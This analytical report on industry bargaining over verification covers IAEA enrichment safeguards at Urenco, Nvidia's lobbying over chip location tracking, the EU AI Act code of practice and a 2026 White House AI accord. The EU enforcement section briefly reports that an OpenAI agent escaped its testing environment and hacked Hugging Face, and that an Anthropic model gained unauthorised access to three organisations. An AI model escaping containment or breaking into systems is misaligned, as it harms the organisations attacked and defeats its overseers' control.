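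Attachments could vary in the number of visits and the methods inspectors used, and in practice the equipment differed too. Friend reports in *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009* that inspectors in Japan and Britain had for years used a particular instrument to check enrichment in the cascade pipes. In Britain, another device monitored 22 cascade pipes continuously.

There is little sign that any firm won an exemption for itself, though with so few plants, terms written for one site could easily have become one. Friend, who was responsible for safeguards at Urenco, wrote that the IAEA's approach was similar at every centrifuge plant it inspected, with allowance for capacity. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* says that the approach "should be applied equally to all technology holders". Equal treatment also protected the operators,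 since none wanted stricter inspections than its competitors faced.

### Newcomers and larger plants

The project could not bind governments outside it. But a country without nuclear weapons that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty already owed the IAEA access to its nuclear material. When such a country built a centrifuge plant, the agency had a model inspection approach ready. The country could negotiate its own attachment, but had played no part in writing the model. Since the approach was similar at all inspected plants by 2009, newcomers seem to have received roughly the same terms as the project's participants, whose own plants were subject to the rules they had written.

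Countries with nuclear weapons were in a much better position. They decide which civilian plants to offer for inspection, and the IAEA chooses among those. Friend reports that most of their enrichment plants, with around three-quarters of the world's capacity, were not under international inspection. Some participants at Urenco's 2009 conference considered this unfair to operators whose plants were inspected. Zhang (2025) reports in *China's Uranium Enrichment* that China now runs three large centrifuge plants for civilian fuel and has greatly expanded its capacity. The gap in inspection between countries with nuclear weapons and those without is far larger than any concession in an attachment, and it comes from the countries' legal status, not from an operator's bargaining.

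The 1983 terms also assumed that inspectors knew where the plants were. That was reasonable while a few stable countries held the technology, but the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan spread it further. Boyer notes that centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity of the older gaseous diffusion process, which makes a secret plant hard to detect. Unannounced access to declared halls does not help inspectors find one. Some participants at the 2009 conference concluded, conveniently for operators, that inspections of declared plants should be only so thorough, because past a certain point a government that wanted to cheat would build a secret plant instead.

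The original terms are harder to apply to larger plants. In a plant with three times the capacity of the earlier example, an operator could make a bomb's worth of material in a month with 0.8 percent of its machines, so inspectors would have to detect a proportionally smaller change in a larger hall. The range of 4 to 12 visits covered only plants of up to 1,000 tonnes.

By 2009 the IAEA wanted to rely more on operators' own data and on random inspections. It hoped to try this at a plant Urenco was building in New Mexico, according to a leaked diplomatic cable, US Mission UNVIE Vienna's *IAEA/Safeguards* (2009). The agency suggested the new methods could cut inspections from about 120 person-days a year to 30. Friend, speaking for Urenco, did not call any of the proposals unacceptable, but he wanted the plant's daily declarations to stay on site and warned that precise enrichment measurements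 might reveal classified information about the centrifuges. He also complained that Urenco was the only one of four international suppliers under IAEA inspection.

Urenco probably had more leverage here than in 1980. The United States did not have to accept inspections at the plant, and the IAEA wanted to inspect it mainly to develop methods for use elsewhere. American and IAEA officials agreed beforehand that they needed the company's support.

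Inspectorates need a working enrichment plant to test new instruments, and few companies have one. Urenco held a conference in 2009 to "discuss and influence" future inspections, and invited governments, inspectors, and staff from plants in eight countries, including Brazil, China and France. *Overview of Conducted Field Trials at URENCO* (2014) describes the company's help with such tests as voluntary and subject to its own operating limits. Urenco (2024) has since announced a centre at its Capenhurst site in England for testing inspection technology and training its users.

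## Nvidia and the location tracking of AI chips

A government that wants to track the location of AI chips depends on Nvidia for much the same reason that inspectors who wanted to test new instruments in enrichment plants had to ask Urenco for help. Nvidia's chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and its engineers know better than any official what those chips can do. Since May 2025 the U.S. Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. The bill is a national measure against smuggling to China, so Nvidia has been bargaining with its own government rather than with a treaty conference. But an international agreement might use the same checks, and Nvidia would have to do much of the work.

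### Signals, statements and visits

One way to locate a chip is to time a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, so the time taken sets an upper limit on the distance:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance between server and chip, c is the speed of light (about 300 kilometres per millisecond) and t is the time between question and answer. Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Singapore. If the chip answers a server there within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a signal would need at least 13 milliseconds for the round trip, so the chip can't be in mainland China. Timings from several servers narrow the area further. A slow answer is inconclusive, since a busy network also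 causes delays.

The alternatives need no new technology. In an attestation, a company formally states where its chips are, and the government can punish it if the statement is false. In a site audit, an auditor visits the data centre, counts the chips and compares them with the records. These correspond roughly to the declarations and routine inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The choice of method also determines who does the work. Audits mainly burden the data centre's owner, while timed signals require the chip's designer to supply software or hardware that can respond to them. Nvidia therefore has more reason than its customers to care which method a government picks.

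Under an international agreement, location checks could confirm that declared chips are still at their declared sites. Inspectors could do this without seeing a model, its training data or the code running on the chips, so the checks would expose fewer secrets than most inspections. For the same reason, the checks would not show what the chips were computing. They would also miss undeclared chips, unless the designer or the factory supplied a list of all the chips it had sold.

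### The Chip Security Act, from 2025 to 2026

The original Chip Security Act bill of May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department, which controls exports, 180 days to require a security mechanism on advanced chips shipped abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a slower version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a critic with no legal background, compares the two versions.

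| Step | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Set up reports of diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Require stronger mechanisms that the department considers appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

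The periods in the first three rows start when the bill becomes law. If that happened in December 2026, exporters might not need any mechanism until December 2027, or a stronger one until the end of 2030. The department could act sooner, because the deadlines are upper limits.

The March text also leaves the department a wide choice of methods. It defines a "chip security mechanism" as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, such as a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's approved site, and any one of these would be enough. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice. The enrichment inspectors of the 1980s insisted on random dates and access within two hours, so the bill's minimum is weak by that standard.

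Another phrase may matter more to Nvidia, the requirement that the chosen mechanism allow reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The techniques used must be feasible and appropriate on the day the bill becomes law. The department's best-informed source on whether timed signals are feasible is Nvidia, which would have to supply them. If Nvidia said its chips were not ready, officials would find it hard to argue and could legally settle for audits.

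It is unclear who asked for these changes. Rehman assumes that the industry secured the longer deadlines, mainly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, but gives no evidence. The guess is reasonable, since the association opposed the bill in the same month. However, lawmakers may also have doubted that the department could write workable rules in six months.

The bill has two further gaps that matter for a treaty. It covers only chips that leave the United States or move within or between foreign countries, so China would learn nothing from it about American data centres. It also allows but does not require the department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants these records to be compulsory because they could later help to verify a treaty. They would be the closest equivalent to the declarations a chemical company makes, except that the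 exporting country would compile them.

### What the industry said and what Nvidia knew

When lawmakers introduced the bill, they said the technology already existed. Nvidia did not confirm this publicly. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor how their chips perform across several data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

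Three months later the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote that the bill's tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had discussed the technical questions with him and reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

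This account rests only on Foster's recollection, and he wants the bill to pass. He said that Nvidia's staff never put anything in writing, and the company did not answer the magazine's questions. Fleet Intelligence still makes his account more believable, because if Nvidia can already tell which country a chip is in, it has solved at least part of the problem.

The association's statement may also have been true. "Potentially infeasible" is a cautious phrase, and a task that Nvidia could manage might have been much harder for a smaller chip company. An association that speaks for all its members can honestly report a difficulty its largest member doesn't have. Nvidia benefited because the association's letter cast doubt on the bill without Nvidia having to say publicly that its own chips could not comply.

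The chemical industry handled a similar question more openly. Its association ran trial inspections at members' plants and shared what it learned, which helped negotiators write rules that both sides could use. If Foster is right, Nvidia could have settled the question of feasibility with a short public statement or a demonstration. It had little reason to, since doubt about feasibility was one of the better arguments against a bill it didn't want. With thousands of chemical companies, another firm could have volunteered a plant if one refused, but only Nvidia can show what its chips will do with its cooperation.

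Foster did not ask the company's staff why they weren't already using such tools voluntarily. He plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and someone would verify that licence before the chip could connect.

### China sales on special terms

While Congress considered the bill, Nvidia was negotiating with the White House about what it could sell to China. The company had designed the H20 chip for that market after earlier American restrictions. In early April 2025, the industry expected the Trump administration to restrict the H20 too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. The administration dropped the plan, Feng and Allyn (2025) reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*.

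Despite the reprieve, the Commerce Department restricted the H20 before the end of April, then reversed itself again in July. According to S&P Global, Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would get licences. In August the administration agreed to let American chips into China in return for a reported 15 percent of the revenue, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*. In December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, for a 25 percent share.

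These terms were specific to one firm. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department also approved sales by AMD, a smaller American chip designer. But the H20 and H200 are Nvidia products, so no other company could use a decision about them. The Chemical Weapons Convention's exemption for fonofos also named a product, but it was in a treaty text that any producer could rely on. Nvidia's terms came from talks with the president's staff and changed three times between April and August 2025.

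The revenue share is an odd condition for a security rule, because a payment to the U.S. Treasury does not reduce any risk from selling the chip to China. The government could instead have required the buyer to accept location checks as a condition of the licence. This was a good opportunity to ask for them, since Nvidia wanted the licence and the government could refuse it.

Nvidia won an exemption from its own government but has found few customers, so the terms have so far earned it much less than the dispute about them might suggest. Stocktwits' *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC* reports that the company sold only $50 million of H20 chips in one quarter of 2025, compared with total sales to China of $4.03 billion in the third quarter of 2023. The government's 15 percent share of the H20 sales would have been $7.5 million. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200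 chips and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, though less advanced chips had still brought in $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter.

### How Nvidia lobbied

Nvidia was new to lobbying on this scale. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*, it spent close to $1 million in the first quarter of 2025, about six times the $160,000 it had paid two lobbying firms in the same quarter of 2024. By the third quarter the figure was $1.9 million, according to Legis1. The company publicly argued that restrictions could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI.

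Nvidia also worked through the Semiconductor Industry Association. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a longtime member of the association's board, helped direct its lobbying to preserve sales to China. The campaign cost nearly $10.5 million, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (December 2026). The article's sources said Teter also spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

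Bombardini and Trebbi found that most industries lobby either almost entirely through individual firms or almost entirely through associations. Nvidia used both, which suggests that the distinction matters less when one member of an association is much larger than the rest. The whole $10.5 million campaign came to about 0.25% of Nvidia's sales to China in that single quarter of 2023. As Mancur Olson's argument predicts, a company with so much at stake would have paid for all of it alone if necessary.

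Nvidia's clearest success came in late 2025, when negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act from the final version of that year's defence bill. The act would have made chip companies serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to China. In September its supporters were pressing Senate leaders to bring it to the floor, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). The Senate put it in its version of the bill. Nvidia had lobbied against the act with the White House's support. Huang also met privately with Trump and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee to argue for lighter export controls.

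Nvidia won after the Senate had already approved the GAIN AI Act, so it needed to influence only the few people who settle the final text, rather than persuade a majority. A company whose chief executive can meet with the president can reach those people more easily. Sterling Chemicals and Dixie Chemical had to make their case in letters and testimony to a Senate committee, and neither got the treaty changed.

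Nvidia's ties to the Commerce Department may have been just as valuable. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, insiders allege that investigations of smuggled Nvidia chips stalled in the department, and that its investigators turned to the FBI. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December 2026. If the allegation is true, the Chip Security Act would let officials who impeded smuggling investigations choose how to track the chips.

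### The reversal in the autumn of 2026

Nvidia's position was weakening before any scandal. In July 2026, senators were planning to add three export control bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that all three had bipartisan support.

| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
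| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months; restricts remote use of advanced chips by Chinese firms; gives Congress 30 days to block other licences |
| Chip Security Act | Makes the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines |

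The Chinese embassy objected to the bills as an attack on global supply chains. Its reaction suggests that the tracking system could be hard to reuse in a treaty. Chinese officials would first encounter location verification as part of a package meant to keep advanced chips out of China, and they might not trust it later as a neutral way to check both sides.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and reportedly passed them to data centres in unknown places, probably including China. The company said it took American export law extremely seriously.

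Trump at first called for Apple's Tim Cook to take over at Nvidia, but later pressed for Huang's return. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). He also took credit for the decision, telling reporters, "I made the deal" (*How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift over China chip*, 2026).

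Nvidia made concessions of its own. Its board set up a committee on national security and export control, advised by outside experts, and created the post of chief compliance officer. On 30 November the company announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, software that can track processors for American government audits. Eight months earlier, Nvidia's trade association had called this kind of check potentially infeasible.

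The administration still saw no need for new laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But Huang's return angered many lawmakers in both parties. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the Megaspeed affair "just the tip of the iceberg" in BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026).

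Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the three bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the bills to the defence bill and needed only Scott's approval. He gave it shortly before opening a televised hearing at which Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Jim Banks, who had sponsored the GAIN AI Act, said Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting him and was now claiming to support his bill.

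The bills were not yet law on 4 December. Congressional leaders had not yet published the final text of the defence bill, and the House and Senate had not yet voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so anything in the final text is very likely to become law. But negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act at this stage a year earlier, and the published version of the Chip Security Act may also differ from the one the House committee passed in March.

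### What Nvidia won and why it stopped winning

The GAIN AI Act is the only measure that Nvidia helped to block outright, and the White House may have mattered more than the company in its defeat. Nvidia's influence on the Chip Security Act is harder to judge. The bill was still not law about 19 months after its introduction, but most bills never become law, and Congress has many reasons to be slow. The March 2026 rewrite added about six months to the first deadline and a year to the assessment of stronger mechanisms, and it left the department free not to require them. The industry wanted a weaker bill and got one, which suggests but does not prove that Nvidia or its association caused the change.

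The US government can forbid Nvidia to ship any chip abroad without a location check, so the company's market share did not give it a veto. Nvidia could refuse the checks only by giving up its foreign sales. Its advantages in bargaining were its technical knowledge and its access to the president and the Commerce Department, though it owed both to its size.

That access protected Huang's job better than it protected Nvidia's position in Congress. Trump could press Nvidia's board to take Huang back, but he could not make Cotton, Banks or Scott drop the bills, even though all three are Republicans. Democrats had also won control of the next Congress in the November midterms, and analysts expected it to tighten chip controls further. Nvidia may have stopped resisting because it expected better terms in December than in January, though Huang's recent troubles are enough to explain the decision.

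The scandal probably removed the last obstacle. It cannot explain why senators wanted the three bills in July, but Scott had not supported them before the scandal and did so three weeks after Huang resigned. Nobody could say where Megaspeed's chips had gone, which was the problem the Chip Security Act was meant to solve. Concentration hurt Nvidia here, because a scandal at one company changed the politics of the whole industry within weeks. A scandal at one of 2,000 chemical firms would have embarrassed only that firm and perhaps its association.

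Other dominant suppliers still got softer terms in the same negotiations. The first version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, from servicing restricted tools in China. The revised version would require them to get American permission instead. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so it had a strong interest in the change, whether or not it asked for it. A permission system also gives each company something to negotiate about later, much as the H20 licences did.

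Nvidia may yet influence the location checks in the same way. If the defence bill passes in the form that leaders agreed, the Commerce Department will choose between tracking and inventory monitoring. By then, many foreign neoclouds may already be running Fleet Intelligence, and officials with a year to meet their deadline could easily decide that it satisfies the law. That would get checks working sooner, but Nvidia would have designed the system that monitors its own exports, and AMD and other rivals might have to match Nvidia's standard.

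## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice: firms that signed, signed in part or refused

AI developers have bargained with European officials twice over what they must disclose about their models, and both times it was clear what each company wanted. The first time was in late 2023, when EU governments were settling the terms of the AI Act, a binding law. The second was in July 2025, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, invited each company to sign a voluntary code on how to comply with the Act. Most of these developers are American, like Nvidia, but Nvidia bargained with the government that controls its exports. The EU is a foreign regulator to most of these developers, and its main power over them is control of access to its market.

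### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the makers of foundation models, large models that other companies build products on. The final law calls these models general-purpose AI models. Few European companies made them. The best known were Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, and Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, Germany. Both pressed for lighter rules. Mistral had political connections through one of its advisers, Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022.

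In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy took a joint position close to what the two companies wanted. They proposed codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, according to the Euractiv report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* adds that the codes would have been open to large and small providers and binding on those that signed. No outside body would have checked whether a developer kept its promises. In the joint paper, as quoted by Verdict, the governments wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology". AI experts warned the German government on 28 November that leaving foundation models out of the Act would be a historic failure.

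The two companies had an advantage because France and Germany had very few companies that might one day compete with American developers. Neither company had close to a pivotal share of the world's AI industry, but in Robert Putnam's two-level game, a firm matters to negotiators through its domestic political importance, and even a small company can be hard to ignore at home. It is difficult to say how much the lobbying added, because a government that wants a national champion may protect it without being asked.

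### The threshold and the open-source exemption

The three governments did not get their way. Under the deal reached in December 2023, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

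A common rule of thumb for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Mistral's first model had about 7 billion parameters. If such a model trained on 8 trillion tokens, it would need about 3.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold.

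Mistral also published the weights (trained parameters) of its early models, so anyone can run a copy. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, but Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Publishing the weights therefore helps a small developer much more than a leading one. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta plans to keep its advanced Muse Wonder model proprietary anyway.

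Both terms suited Mistral in 2023, but they are general rules, not exemptions for one firm. Any developer below the threshold benefits, as small producers do under the thresholds in the chemical treaty. Very few companies could afford a training run above the threshold in 2023, so the heaviest duties fell on a handful of mostly American developers. The relief for those below the threshold may be temporary, because the threshold is a fixed number and a successful company tends to use more compute for each new model.

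The Act leaves room for individual bargaining. A company above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can place a model below the threshold in the stricter class. An exemption would benefit only the company that won it, though any company could ask for one.

### What outsiders can check

The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Independent experts had drafted it in consultation with companies and other groups, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called it "aligned with their needs" in a statement quoted by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The code has three separately written chapters, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy that the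 Act requires. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for judging and limiting the risks of its models. It sends the framework and a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. Independent evaluators must also test each model, unless the company shows that the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The company must report serious incidents within days. The public sees at most summaries of what the company submits.

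These duties resemble the declarations in an arms control treaty, with some outside testing added, but they include no equivalent of routine inspections. The company usually chooses its own evaluators, and other governments have no right to see the findings.

The law itself goes much further than the code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out how the Commission can evaluate a model whether or not its provider signed the code. The Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the machines that host it, and this access can match or exceed what the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did.

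An AI company has less control over what evaluators see than a chemical plant has under managed access. Access must suit the evaluation's purpose, but the Commission sets the terms, and the company may not impose limits that would seriously hinder the work. The evaluators' duty of confidentiality is the main protection for the company's secrets. The company can object to an outside expert, and the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Considering these contracts protects the experts' independence but may rule out some of the people who know the models best.

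### Who signed and why

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral had been among the European companies that asked for a two-year delay to the Act, a request the Commission refused, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. A signature on the safety chapter does not prove that a company has a model with systemic risk, because companies without such a model can sign voluntarily, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

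OpenAI described the code as a workable way to meet the rules and expand in Europe. Before Microsoft signed, its president, Brad Smith, said the company welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Google signed but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. It said the Act and the code promoted safety in part, but that other requirements were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach", as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports. The company has since stated that it has not signed the code and instead respects websites' opt-out signals directly, according to Maynard, who compiles a dataset of training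 summaries. The Commission still lists xAI under the safety chapter, so the statement probably refers to copyright.

Meta did not sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025). He objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. The American government also criticised the code and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

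Epoch AI's estimates of the five large developers' compute give a rough idea of how much these choices matter.

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Chapters signed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | All three |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | All three |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | All three |
| Meta | about 1 million | None |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | Safety and Security |

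The four firms that signed the safety chapter had about 84 percent of the group's compute. If the code were the whole regime and had to cover 90 percent of that compute, Meta's refusal alone would make it fail.

### What refusal saves and what it costs

Meta had no such veto because the Act binds it whether or not it signs the Code. The Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For models sold in Europe, the Act is meant to bring g, the compellable fraction in the earlier formula for a pivotal firm, close to 1.

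Suppose following the code would cost a company $20 million a year, but $15 million of this pays for work the Act requires anyway. Refusing the code would then save at most $5 million, rather than the $20 million it would save if the Act didn't exist. A company that refuses must also prove its compliance in some other way. If that costs an extra $3 million, the saving falls to $2 million, and if it costs more than $5 million, the company would be better off signing.

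Kaplan's complaint that the code exceeds the Act implies that the first of these differences is large. A company that believed the code merely spelled out the law would gain little by refusing. Companies can disagree about this in good faith because they have different products and lawyers. Meta and xAI may also have objected to particular wording for reasons of principle or legal strategy that do not show up as a yearly cost.

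The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi reports that they were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. BABL AI's *Meta Refuses to Sign EU's AI Code, Citing Legal Overreach* (2025) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that EU officials said companies that stayed out might be watched more closely. Signatories also have a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently. A company that refuses outright gives up this chance to influence how officials interpret the rules.

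The code therefore let each company choose its terms without negotiating an exemption. xAI could accept one chapter and reject two because the drafters had kept them separate, and any other company could have done the same. But xAI must still meet the Act's duties on transparency and copyright by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means".

A company can avoid the law altogether only by keeping a model out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with Llama models that could process images, blaming unpredictable European regulation. Withholding a model puts some pressure on the EU, whose businesses want the best tools, but the company loses customers to rivals that stay.

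### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have another year, according to PPC Land. The office can now request documents, evaluate models and demand corrections. The Commission can also block a model from the market as an urgent interim measure, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover. Meta's maximum fine would have been nearly $5 billion, based on its 2024 revenue.

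Governments had meanwhile reopened the Act. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent information site, the package rolled back nothing that already applied, so model providers kept their duties. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the package also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. Companies such as Meta and Google, which put their own models into their own products, will therefore deal mostly with one regulator rather than the 27 national ones they might have faced.

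The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests covered security, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of models in use. She said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Meta did not immediately say whether it was one.

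The first companies that the press identified as under investigation, OpenAI and Anthropic, were full signatories. The Commission was investigating them after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the office had asked for more information, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed since.

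So signing has not protected a company from scrutiny when something goes wrong. It is unclear whether refusing has made scrutiny more likely. There is no public sign that the AI Office has treated Meta or xAI more harshly under the Act, and it appears to have fined no model provider so far. The Commission opened an investigation of Musk's platform X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with xAI's Grok, but it did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

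Signing the code has also been a poor guide to who follows the rules. According to Maynard, Meta published the required training summary for its Muse Spark model while Anthropic and Mistral, both full signatories, had yet to use the official template, though both have since published summaries. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) judged most summaries too vague to be useful. It found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others had recently released models. No Chinese developer has signed the code either, and some may care less than Meta does about losing European sales.

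OpenAI and Anthropic may benefit from the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market, though it was not written for them. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the exemption puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the EU's broad powers would not cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, and the companies with the most advanced unreleased models would gain the most.

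The AI Office is also small, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It has few developers to supervise, which makes the job easier, and a new whistleblower channel lets employees report violations that their companies hide. But the signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk, pointed out that the strictest duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including how much compute a company has used, which normally decides whether the strictest duties apply.

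## The White House accord of 2026 and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Meta refused to sign any part of Europe's code of practice, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted an American counterpart. President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Four days earlier, a federal appeals court had ruled that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic, one of the six, from its supply chain after the company refused a contract term. Anthropic faced the administration alone in that dispute, but alongside rivals that wanted similar terms in the accord.

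### From a state dinner to a signed accord

The idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, as Gold reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026). They sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, combines Gold's account with one from Politico. Zuckerberg discussed some principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, then circulated a draft before the executives had lunch with Trump at the White House. Huang, who knew Trump well from lobbying over chip exports, helped gather support among the guests.

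Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. It is unclear which parts came from the officials, so Meta may have proposed the terms without settling all of them. Politico relied on anonymous sources, and Meta declined to comment, but Politico confirmed Gold's account with five people familiar with the meeting.

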